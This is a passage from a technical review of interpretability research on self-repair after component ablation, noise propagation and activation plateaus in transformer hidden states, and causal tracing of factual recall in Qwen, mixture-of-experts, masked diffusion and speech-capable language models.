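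Copy-suppression heads are attention heads that also erase, by attending to a word the model is already about to predict and lowering its logit. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that these heads reduced the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits in the intact model. When the researchers removed the ten name-finding heads, this reduction shrank by 0.32. All the other heads and MLPs together contributed another 0.51. These two amounts and the 0.14 from normalisation add up to the total of 0.97.

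### A new response or a constant opposition

Removing a component gives only two measurements, one with it and one without. They can't distinguish a module that switches on after a loss from one that always pushes against the component and simply pushes less when the component is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the damage in steps. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of a true-or-false judgement. They set these neurons to a dose $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neurons their values for the opposite answer. Then they measured how much each later unit supported the right judgement, and fitted

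$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose a unit has an own value of 0.5 and a slope $\gamma$ of −0.8. It opposes the judgement in the intact model (0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3) and supports it when the signal is gone (0.5). The unit follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that switches on when needed.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the units' contributions at two doses in between fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). This is good evidence against a threshold at which repair begins, at least on this task. The proportion of negative slopes may not hold for other units, because the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The compensation is still real if units respond in proportion to their input,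 but the result changes the explanation of self-repair.

### What a small drop can hide

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. This small drop understates the heads' importance because eight known backup heads partly compensated for the removal. Their combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, the lead fell by another 0.57 logits.

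The same problem makes the backups hard to detect. Removing one from an intact model does little because the name movers are still working, but removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can get identical scores from any method that examines one component at a time in the intact model.

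Their remedy is to measure the effect of removing each candidate twice, first with the main heads in place and then without them, and to rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 for picking out the eight backups, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Freezing the normalisation raised the score to 0.983, so a smaller divisor does not explain why the backups' effects grew. When the researchers removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to any disturbance of that size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed and disturbances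 of equal size did not reproduce it.

A small drop after damage is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. If another head took over the component's role, the drop understates what the component does in the intact model. If a later module was already erasing most of the component's output before the damage, the drop fairly measures the component's net contribution, and the direct effect overstates it. Comparing the drop with the direct effect shows that repair took place, but a researcher has to examine the later modules one by one to tell which kind it was.

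Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides them. Borderline components are easier to miss, as are any whose loss the model repairs completely, which nearly happened with the name movers.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They removed enough name-finding heads from each model to take away 0.5 logits of direct effect. Later modules in the smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead ended slightly higher than before the removal. Those in the largest model restored about 0.12.

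Much of the difference came from copy-suppression heads, which reduced the right name's lead by 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to release. Other heads in the largest model still responded. In a second experiment with slightly more damage, the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.58 logits, and the loss grew to 0.88 when the researchers kept the main backup heads from changing their outputs.

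The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models, but both sets of results come from a single task with templated sentences. The split between suppression and other repair is less certain than the total repair, because the researchers counted two suppression heads in every model, regardless of how many heads the model had. Repair also depends on factors other than model size. In the second experiment, Pythia-6.9B repaired about a third of the loss, while a Chinchilla model of nearly the same size repaired 70%, though the two studies used different tasks and removed different components.

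### Why models repair themselves

It is surprising that training produces backup heads, since no one removes a model's heads in normal use. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small, suggested dropout as the cause. Dropout during training favors models that have more than one route to an answer. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but Chinchilla was trained without it and still shows self-repair, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it might strengthen it.

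Testing that would require two models that differ only in dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained such models, and those without dropout were more capable and easier to edit, but the study did not measure self-repair. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families. The two exceptions, GPT-2 and Phi, are the ones with dropout in their design, so this kind of correction doesn't depend on dropout either.

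McGrath and colleagues offered another conjecture, "natural dropout", in which a training update may occasionally break a component by accident, and a model with backups would suffer less. No one seems to have tested this directly. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that repair of one name-mover head grew steadily as a model trained further on the name task, until it shifted abruptly. Further training can therefore strengthen repair, but accidental breakage is only one possible reason.

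Rushing and Nanda favour a third explanation, iterative inference, though they call it speculative. On this view, the hidden state holds an estimate of the prediction, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can perform the same function, and the first to do so also adds a signal to the hidden state that the function has been performed. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing, so a later head performs the function instead.

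Two experiments fit this account. Adding the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to that head's own input shrank its direct effect, and adding more shrank it further. In the name task, the backup heads began to copy names when they were given the state that the name movers normally read. However, later modules don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Those jobs may be too basic, and others too complex, for several layers to share.

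Recent studies support gradual refinement but do little to test its link to repair. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the second half of a model's layers mostly adjusts the output distribution. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) ran a range of layers repeatedly in already trained models and got results consistent with refinement. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) comes closest to testing the link, using models that make predictions from tables of data. Those models recovered from the loss of middle and late layers but not early ones, and a model that reused one layer in a loop performed about as well as one with six separate layers. Iterative inference predicts these results, but no one has yet weakened refinement in a model and checked whether repair weakens too.

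Some self-repair may be a by-product of how the model normally works. Repair by normalisation follows from dividing by the state's size. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression corrects an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead peaked before the last layer and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. Overshoot and suppression also broadly rose and fell together during training. If suppression does correct an overshoot, its weakening after damage is a side effect. Backup heads that copy the name themselves are harder to explain this way, and iterative inference is a more plausible account of them.

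## How noise added between layers fades or grows

Self-repair experiments remove one contribution from the model. Adding random noise to a hidden state partway through the network instead leaves every contribution in place and pushes the state in a direction that usually corresponds to no concept. The experimenter restores nothing afterward, so any recovery comes from the later layers or from the arithmetic of the running sum. The same thing happens in causal tracing, where noise added to the embeddings passes through dozens of layers before reaching the output.

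### Separating direction from size

The experimenter saves the hidden states $h^{(k)}$ from a clean run. In a second run, they add a vector $\delta$ to one token's state after layer $\ell$ and let the rest of the network run. At each later layer $k$ they can compare the perturbed state $\tilde h^{(k)}$ with the clean one. The relative drift is the distance between them as a share of the clean state's length:

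$$R_k = \frac{\|\tilde h^{(k)} - h^{(k)}\|}{\|h^{(k)}\|}$$

The projection measures how much of the perturbation remains along its original direction:

$$P_k = \frac{(\tilde h^{(k)} - h^{(k)}) \cdot \delta}{\|\delta\|}$$

The experimenter can also track the cosine similarity between the two states, and the change in the model's output.

Adding a vector to the state usually changes both its direction and its length. With thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the state, so noise as long as the state turns it by about 45° and makes it about 1.41 times longer. The next module reads a normalised copy of the state, which removes the extra length. But the state itself stays longer, so later module outputs of ordinary size turn it less than they otherwise would. A perturbation that points along the state changes only its length and hardly affects what the next module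 reads.

Rotating the state removes this complication:

$$h(\alpha) = \cos\alpha \; h + \sin\alpha \; \|h\| \, \hat d_\perp$$

Here $\hat d_\perp$ is the chosen direction with its component along $h$ removed, scaled to length one. The rotation doesn't change the state's length, so the angle $\alpha$ alone determines the size of the perturbation, and the experimenter can compare directions fairly. A rotation of 40° moves the state by 68% of its length.

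Rotation also provides a control for activation patching. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took cases where copying a hidden state into another run had produced the right answer, then rotated the copied state without changing its length. Success fell steadily as the rotation increased, but 20.7% of the patches still worked when the direction was completely random, so about a fifth of the apparent recovery didn't depend on the content of the copied state.

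### Plateaus around real hidden states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the last token's state near the start of GPT-2 small and measured the KL divergence of the output from the clean run. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started instead from artificial states, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real states, the output began to change immediately. The flat region, or activation plateau, therefore surrounds states that the model produces and isn't a general property of the space of hidden states.

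The usual noise in causal tracing turns an embedding by about 72°, well past the edge of this plateau. Noise of one standard deviation turns it by 45°, close to the edge, which may be why Meng and colleagues found that level too weak. The match is only suggestive, because they added noise to the input embeddings of a larger model.

Artificial states can be hard to make realistic. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani and colleagues built states from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. These states did not have plateaus like those around real ones. In GPT-2 small, random directions drawn evenly from the whole space disturbed the output much less than random directions with the covariance of real states. Lee and Heimersheim found in *Investigating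 Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that a better random baseline removed an apparent anomaly in how strongly sparse-autoencoder errors affect the output. Heimersheim has since become less confident in the 2024 finding that directions towards other real states are especially disruptive.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus by moving gradually from one prompt's state to another's. With unrelated prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed sharply in the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. With the similar prompts "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The output of untrained models also changed at a nearly constant rate, and the change in the middle became sharper with more training and in larger models. Plateaus therefore result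 from training rather than from the transformer architecture alone.

In GPT-2 Large, MLPs appear to cause the plateaus. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved a hidden state in steps from one prompt's value to another's while holding every attention output, or every MLP output, at its average over all the steps. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, but freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus. Plateaus also became flatter as the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement increased, so the effect must come from many MLPs each contributing a little. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave nearly identical curves, but it had been fine-tuned from a model with LayerNorm and might have learned a substitute.

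This set-up may understate the role of attention. The two prompts differed only in their last token, so the earlier states that attention reads were the same throughout.

### Whether some directions are privileged

One theory attributes plateaus to superposition, the idea that a model represents more features (concepts or properties) than its hidden state has dimensions. The feature directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature also produces a small false signal along other feature directions. If the model computes with these features, it needs to suppress the false signals and keep the real ones. A perturbation concentrated on one feature should therefore be suppressed less than one of equal size spread over several.

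Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma was the only model family in which Janiak and colleagues had not seen the usual pattern. For 30 short web texts, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the last token's state at layer 2 and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. They found the angle at which this movement crossed a threshold, first for each direction and then for mixtures of two directions.

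Let $x$ be the amount of perturbation along the first direction, as a fraction of the amount that would cross the threshold alone, and let $y$ be the same for the second. They fitted the mixtures that just reach the threshold with

$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, the two parts combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. An even mixture needs 71% of each single-direction perturbation, so its total size equals that of one such perturbation and neither direction is special. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture needs 74% of each and must be about 5% larger in total than a single-direction perturbation. If each direction had a completely independent threshold, the mixture would need 100% of each and be 41% larger.

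| Type of direction | Median exponent $p$ |
|---|---|
| Contrastive: average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.30 |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder directions | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for the largest downstream effect | 2.16 |
| Random | 2.02 |
| Average difference between randomly paired states | 2.02 |
| Directions in which real states vary most | 1.97 |

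The fifth row is the strictest control, because its directions differ from contrastive ones only in that the paired prompts share no concept. When the researchers gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive result also held when they added the perturbation instead of rotating the state, and it held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B.

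A 5% difference is small, but it may be larger along the model's real features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along test directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them. Contrastive directions probably also align imperfectly with the model's real features.

The result shows that the network treats some directions differently, but not that it corrects errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could also occur because the network has learned a general robustness, or because later layers tend to return unusual states to the region where real ones lie. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

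### Dilution, normalisation and correction

Because the hidden state is a running sum, the difference between the perturbed and clean states at the same token is exactly

$$\tilde h^{(k)} - h^{(k)} = \delta + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{k} \left(\Delta a^{(j)} + \Delta m^{(j)}\right)$$

where $\Delta a^{(j)}$ and $\Delta m^{(j)}$ are the changes that the perturbation causes in the outputs of later attention and MLP sublayers.

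If no later module responds to the noise, the difference remains $\delta$, but the state usually grows with depth. For example, when the noise has length 1 and the state grows from 100 to 400, relative drift falls from 1% to 0.25%, and the cosine similarity moves closer to 1. This passive dilution protects the prediction because the final normalisation divides the whole state, including the noise, by its larger length. It doesn't remove any noise, so the projection $P_k$ stays the same.

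Dilution also can't create a plateau, because it reduces large and small perturbations by the same factor. A plateau requires a disproportionately weak response to small ones.

Normalisation removes a change in the state's length but barely reduces small random noise. Noise at right angles to the state, with 1% of its length, increases the normalisation divisor by only 0.005%. If one very large error dominates the state, normalisation limits the total size of the next module's input but also shrinks the undamaged entries.

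Active correction occurs when the changes in module outputs point against $\delta$ and cancel part of it, which lowers the projection. To show that a model learned this correction, a researcher would also need to find that it is missing or weaker before training.

Noise can also become harmless because no later module uses it. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) replaced the hidden states of every token except the last with random vectors of the same length. On questions about capital cities, doing this after about 20 to 25 layers no longer affected the answer, in models with roughly 30 layers. By then the last token's hidden state already contained most of the information needed for the answer, so the model could still produce it even though the other states never recovered.

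### Injected concepts and random noise

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to the hidden states of one sentence in Llama 3.1 8B. For a noun such as "Dust", the vector was the word's hidden state minus the average state for other words. Over the following layers, the altered state's cosine similarity to the clean state rose back towards 1, and its projection on the injected vector decayed roughly exponentially. Dilution could explain the rise in cosine similarity, but not the decay in the projection, because they did not divide the projection by the length of the state, so later modules must have added something that opposed the vector.

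Information about the injection remained after the injected vector faded, because attention had already carried a signal to the last token. After an injection into one of five sentences at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to that sentence. When Hahami and colleagues asked the model which of ten sentences they had altered, it was right up to 88% of the time. Fornasiere and colleagues found that models can also locate sentences with added noise, which suggests that information about random perturbations persists too.

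The model's answers were no better than chance for injections at layer 11 or later. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the network having few layers left to process the signal and to it weakening the signal. However, they used vectors of the same length at every layer. Hidden states generally grow with depth, so the later injections were probably also smaller relative to the state.

Random noise can grow or fade, depending on its size and the layer where it is added. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added Gaussian noise to the output of one layer at a time in LLaMA-2-7B to predict which layers could best tolerate pruning (the removal of weights). When the noise was 1% of the state's length, relative drift grew if they added the noise in early layers and shrank if they added it in middle or late ones. When the noise was 0.01%, relative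 drift grew regardless of the layer.

Jing and colleagues interpret the shrinkage as active absorption because the perturbed state also turned back towards the clean one. Dilution would produce both changes. They do describe the absolute size of the perturbation as usually decaying, which dilution can't explain, but their curves show relative drift and cosine distance. The best sign of an active response is that layers only a few positions apart sometimes differed greatly in how much noise remained at the end.

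The reversal at 0.01% occurs at a much smaller scale than the plateaus, so the two results need not conflict, even though plateaus should make small perturbations the least harmful. Noise at 1% turns the state by only 0.6°, so noise at either 0.01% or 1% stays far inside a 40° plateau. A perturbation of 0.01% could grow tenfold and still be too small to notice in the output.

Jing and colleagues attribute the reversal to nonlinear parts of the network that matter only when the noise is larger. Rounding might also contribute. They used 16-bit arithmetic, which can round a number by up to about 0.05%, so a perturbation of 0.01% may be no larger than the difference in rounding error between the two runs. They argue that the smooth transition between growth and absorption rules out a numerical artefact, but a fixed level of rounding error would also give a smooth transition as the injected noise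 rose above it. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic would show whether rounding contributes.

Whether the cause is dilution or correction, the absorption scores help identify which layers can tolerate damage. At 70% sparsity in LLaMA-2-7B, adjusting one pruning method according to each layer's absorption lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 30.55 to 23.19, while random adjustments raised it to 36.72.

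### Layers that partly reverse the previous layer

In some models, adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs even without added noise. Patrawala and colleagues compared what each layer adds to the hidden state over about 100,000 tokens. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the additions from adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. OLMo 7B learned it between 5% and 21% of the way through training.

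To test whether a layer responds to the layer before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with that output. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes supplied part of the missing contribution, mostly in the early layers. This resembles self-repair, although hidden states with a layer's output removed never occur in normal use.

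They then used the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. The next layer almost exactly cancelled small changes along many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, but amplified changes along others by about half. The researchers suggest that one layer produces several possible features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly.

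MLPs carry out most of the correction. Their outputs opposed those of both the preceding MLP and the preceding attention sublayer, while attention outputs tended to agree with one another. The evidence that attention helps is less direct. Only attention can supply context from earlier tokens, and corrections were more common on tokens that depend heavily on context, such as digits and punctuation. Corrections also rose by about one per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

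The same mechanism might reduce random noise. About 3,000 of the 4,096 directions in the Jacobian analysis had negative eigenvalues, so the layer opposed changes along them. Random noise has a small component along every direction, so it would shrink on average if the negative eigenvalues outweighed the positive ones. The number of negative eigenvalues doesn't establish that they did, because a few large positive values could outweigh many small negative ones. Patrawala and colleagues scaled existing outputs and did not inject noise.

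GPT-2 and Phi don't show this opposition between adjacent layers. The original causal tracing work used GPT-2 XL, so the opposition probably didn't affect those maps. It could affect new maps of Llama or Qwen models, where a layer may partly reverse a clean state restored at the layer before it. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Large both have plateaus, so plateaus don't require this opposition.

### Hardware faults and missing layers

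A cosmic ray or a worn chip can flip a single bit in a computation. This changes only one number, but flipping a high bit in a 16-bit value can change it by a factor of tens of thousands, so the error is very unlike Gaussian noise. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) simulated such faults in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B while each model computed the first token of its answer.

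Accuracy was similar for faults anywhere in the early and middle layers and lower for faults in the last three or four. On a science question set, Phi scored 85.2% without faults, between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in any of the first 29 layers, and about 80.3% with one in the last three. Huang and colleagues call this natural self-correction, but the advantage is modest, since an early fault still lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, compared with about 5 for a late one. Phi lacks the opposition between adjacent layers, so its recovery must have another source.

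Within the last layer, the most vulnerable part was the MLP's second matrix, which compresses the MLP's internal values back to the size of the hidden state. On yes-or-no questions, a fault there reduced Phi's accuracy from 84.0% to 76.8% and DeepSeek's from 82.1% to 72.1%. The matrices that expand the hidden state at the start of the MLP were the most resilient. Huang and colleagues argue that expansion spreads an error out, while compression concentrates it. A simpler explanation is that an error after the second matrix goes straight into the hidden state, while an error after the expansion matrices must still pass through the rest of the MLP. The experiment identifies where damage does the most harm, but it doesn't identify which modules repair it.

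Middle layers also tolerate larger damage well. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, which agrees with Jing and colleagues' finding that noise in early layers grows. Huang and colleagues found no comparable weakness at the start of the network, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer can stay the same even when the hidden state changes a lot.

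### Which modules restore the prediction

No published study appears to have added random noise in the middle of a network, measured how much of the final probability recovered, and attributed that recovery to individual modules. Shinkle and Heimersheim come closest, but they froze all the MLPs together, moved between two real states instead of adding noise, and measured the distance between outputs. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies individual attention heads, but these help the model report where a perturbation was. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* disabled groups of heads to test whether repair depended on them, but the damage was in the text itself.

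Existing tools could fill this gap. A researcher could run the noisy prompt twice, once with all later modules running normally and once with their outputs frozen at clean values. In the frozen run, only dilution and the final normalisation could reduce the noise's effect on the prediction, so the difference in confidence between the runs would measure the modules' overall response. Unfreezing one module at a time, or applying McGrath and colleagues' compensatory-effect calculation to each, would give individual scores. The researcher would have to average over many draws of noise and test modules both individually and in groups. They would also need to measure the projection and the answer's probability separately, because a module can cancel noise in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, or raise the answer's probability without removing any noise.

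## Tracing results in newer kinds of model

In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs helped most at the last subject token, and restoring attention outputs helped most at the end of the prompt. Researchers have since traced other families of language model, including ones that split each MLP into many smaller ones and ones that fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, as well as models that take speech or images as input. Most show some version of the early site at the subject. The strength of that site and the share of the effect that comes from attention vary a good deal, partly because teams did the tracing differently.

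### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models that predict text from left to right. The models came from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families, and included several Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. For each model, the researchers used 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and added noise of three standard deviations to the subject's embeddings. They then restored attention or MLP outputs and measured the average gain in the right answer's probability.

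In GPT-2 XL and the LLaMA models, the effect of restoring outputs was again concentrated in early MLPs at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs at that token also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more to factual recall than MLPs do.

They also repeated Meng and colleagues' severing test, which points the other way. They held one module at its corrupted output, choosing the layer where that type of module had its most concentrated effect. The table shows how much of the restoration effect this removed:

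| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underrates attention because information can bypass the severed layer. They therefore ran a third test, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens resembled words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered this count substantially in Qwen2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek version, which they take as confirmation. However, the count includes any word associated with the subject, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the model recalls the particular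 fact.

The first two results can both be right. Suppose an early attention layer in Qwen passes on information about who or what the subject is, and later MLPs use it to look up the fact. Restoring that layer would help a corrupted run a lot, because the MLPs would then receive uncorrupted information about the subject. But if the whole state has already been restored, severing the layer would do little harm, because the state contains the same information.

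Choe and colleagues built 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and Qwen's early attention effect remained, which fits this account. Every token before the subject is clean in these prompts, so noise can change the first attention layers' output at the subject only through what the subject token contributes to itself and how strongly it attends to the earlier tokens. Restoring that output probably brings back information about the token's identity, which an MLP would need for a lookup.

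The difference between model families is also less clear than the headline result suggests. GPT-2 Large had a strong early attention effect, and LLaMA-3.2-3B showed none under restoration but a clear one under zeroing. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave inconsistent results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also traced Qwen2.5-7B, using windows of ten layers, and found its main early site in the MLPs, with attention second. Qwen models thus seem to have a strong early attention effect, but the evidence that it is larger than the MLP effect is weak.

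The cause of this reliance on early attention is unknown. Training on R1's outputs didn't create it, because the DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they were built from. Choe and colleagues found no single design feature that separated the families. Qwen models with 336 and 1,920 attention heads both relied on early attention, while GPT-2 XL, with 1,200, did not. Attention type and vocabulary size don't separate LLaMA from Qwen either, since both use the same type of attention and have vocabularies of similar size.

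### Restoring a single expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. A router picks a few of them for each token and adds up their weighted outputs. Restoring the whole block shows that the layer matters, but not which expert is responsible.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored experts individually. Let $c_e(x)$ be what expert $e$ adds to the block's output on prompt $x$, which is zero if the router didn't pick it. They calculated

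$$\delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noised}})$$

and added $\delta_e$ to the block's output in the corrupted run. This swaps the expert's corrupted contribution for its clean one and leaves the other experts alone. If the router picked the expert only in the clean run, the step adds its whole contribution, and if only in the corrupted run, it takes the contribution away.

One study tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. It used 256 CounterFact prompts per model, half to choose a layer and an expert and half to test that choice. The corruption was a single draw of noise at three standard deviations, and the effect was measured by the logit difference between the right answer and a false one from the dataset. All restorations were at the last prompt token, so the study did not test the early site.

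In Qwen3, restoring the block at layer 44 of 48 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the test prompts. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, about half the block's effect, whereas an even split among eight experts would have given each an eighth. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact changed the logit difference by −0.03, so the contribution is specific to the fact.

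Both effects are small. Noise had lowered the logit difference by 5.7, of which the block recovered about 16% and the expert 8%, and the right answer never became the top prediction. When Lu and colleagues varied the noise from one to four standard deviations, the loss ranged from 1.3 to 6.0 logits, but the expert consistently recovered between 7.8% and 8.3% of it.

The expert may mainly promote place names. Its average effect was above 1 logit for facts about headquarters, countries, work locations and administrative regions, and close to zero for genres and sports positions. However, each type of fact had only five to seven test prompts.

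Mixtral gave a different result. Restoring the block at layer 19 of 32 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the best candidate expert contributed only 0.10, less than the average for other active experts in the same layer. Together, the two experts that the router picked in the clean run also recovered 0.46. This match is nearly automatic because the block sums its experts' outputs. Comparing the pair with randomly chosen pairs is a better test, and the router's pair recovered 0.30 more. The two models differ in training, tokenizer and test prompts as well as in their experts, so the contrast doesn't show that smaller experts specialise more.

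### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream start with a row of mask tokens where the answer should go and fill them in over several steps. To trace such a model, an experimenter has to decide where to read the answer and which steps to trace.

"Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models" appends eight masks to the prompt and reads the answer's probability at the first one. It traces a single pass through the network, because tracing several filling-in steps would mix their contributions. It adds the usual noise to the subject, at three standard deviations. The facts come from Meng and colleagues' set of 1,209, limited to those that each model answers correctly. The comparison at equal confidence used 548 facts for LLaDA and 835 for its left-to-right counterpart, LLaMA-3. It used 621 for Dream and 676 for its counterpart, Qwen2.5.

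In these models, every token of a name can attend to the whole name, so nothing in the architecture favours the last one. LLaDA and Dream still had their early MLP site at the last subject token, and attention had the largest effect at the answer position in the upper layers. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it can't have inherited the pattern from a left-to-right model. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and also had some of Qwen's early attention effect. The one exception was DiffuGPT-m, a small model converted from GPT-2 medium, whose effect peaked at the first subject token.

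Setting windows of MLP outputs to zero in otherwise clean runs ranked the layers almost the same way as tracing did, with rank correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to have created the early site.

Attention in both directions may explain why the peak was lower than in the left-to-right models, even when the models were equally confident on uncorrupted input. If several tokens of a name each hold information about the whole name, then after one is restored, the answer position still receives corrupted information from the others.

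Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA on CounterFact facts with a different corruption. They replaced the subject with mask tokens, which the model meets constantly in training, so the corrupted run stays close to familiar input. Restoring outputs at the subject's tokens recovered these shares of the lost confidence:

| Restored outputs | Share recovered |
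|---|---|
| First attention layer (layer 0) | 23.8% |
| First MLP (layer 0) | −1.5% |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 78.1% |
| First attention layer and MLPs in layers 1–8 | 94.3% |
| All attention and MLP outputs in layers 0–8 | 93.6% |

Recovery in LLaDA can therefore be nearly complete. In the noise study, recovery at the last subject token peaked at 14% to 49%, depending on clean confidence. The peak may be low partly because the experimenter restored so little, but the two studies also used different corruptions.

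Windows of ten layers also produced a second MLP peak, at layers 18 to 25. When Guo and colleagues tested layers one at a time, no MLP scored above about 3%, and they concluded that the late peak was an artefact of adding up many small effects. But the early MLPs had equally small effects individually, and eight of them together recovered 78%, so single-layer scores alone can't show that the early peak is a site of recall and the late one isn't.

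Guo and colleagues then examined the first attention layer by limiting which tokens the subject could attend to. Attending only to the words that state the relation, such as "is located in", preserved 84% of the layer's effect, while attending only within the subject's name preserved 21%. They propose that this layer mixes the relation into the subject's state and that the early MLPs look up the combination. A left-to-right model can't mix in the relation this way when it comes after the subject.

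The mixing is well supported, but its role in the lookup is less certain. At the first layer, the relation words have the same embeddings in the clean and corrupted runs, so restored attention to those words can carry information about the subject only through how strongly the subject attended to each one. Some of the recovery could come from a better guess based on the relation. The table also doesn't show that the MLPs depend on this layer, because their restored outputs came from a clean run in which the attention had already been applied.

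### Speech and images

SpiritLM is a version of Llama 2 that also accepts speech, which it converts into a sequence of discrete tokens. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* compared SpiritLM's tracing maps for written and spoken versions of the same kind of factual prompt. It used 754 prompts and added noise to the subject. The researchers generated the spoken versions with a text-to-speech program and aligned the audio with the transcript to find which speech tokens covered the subject.

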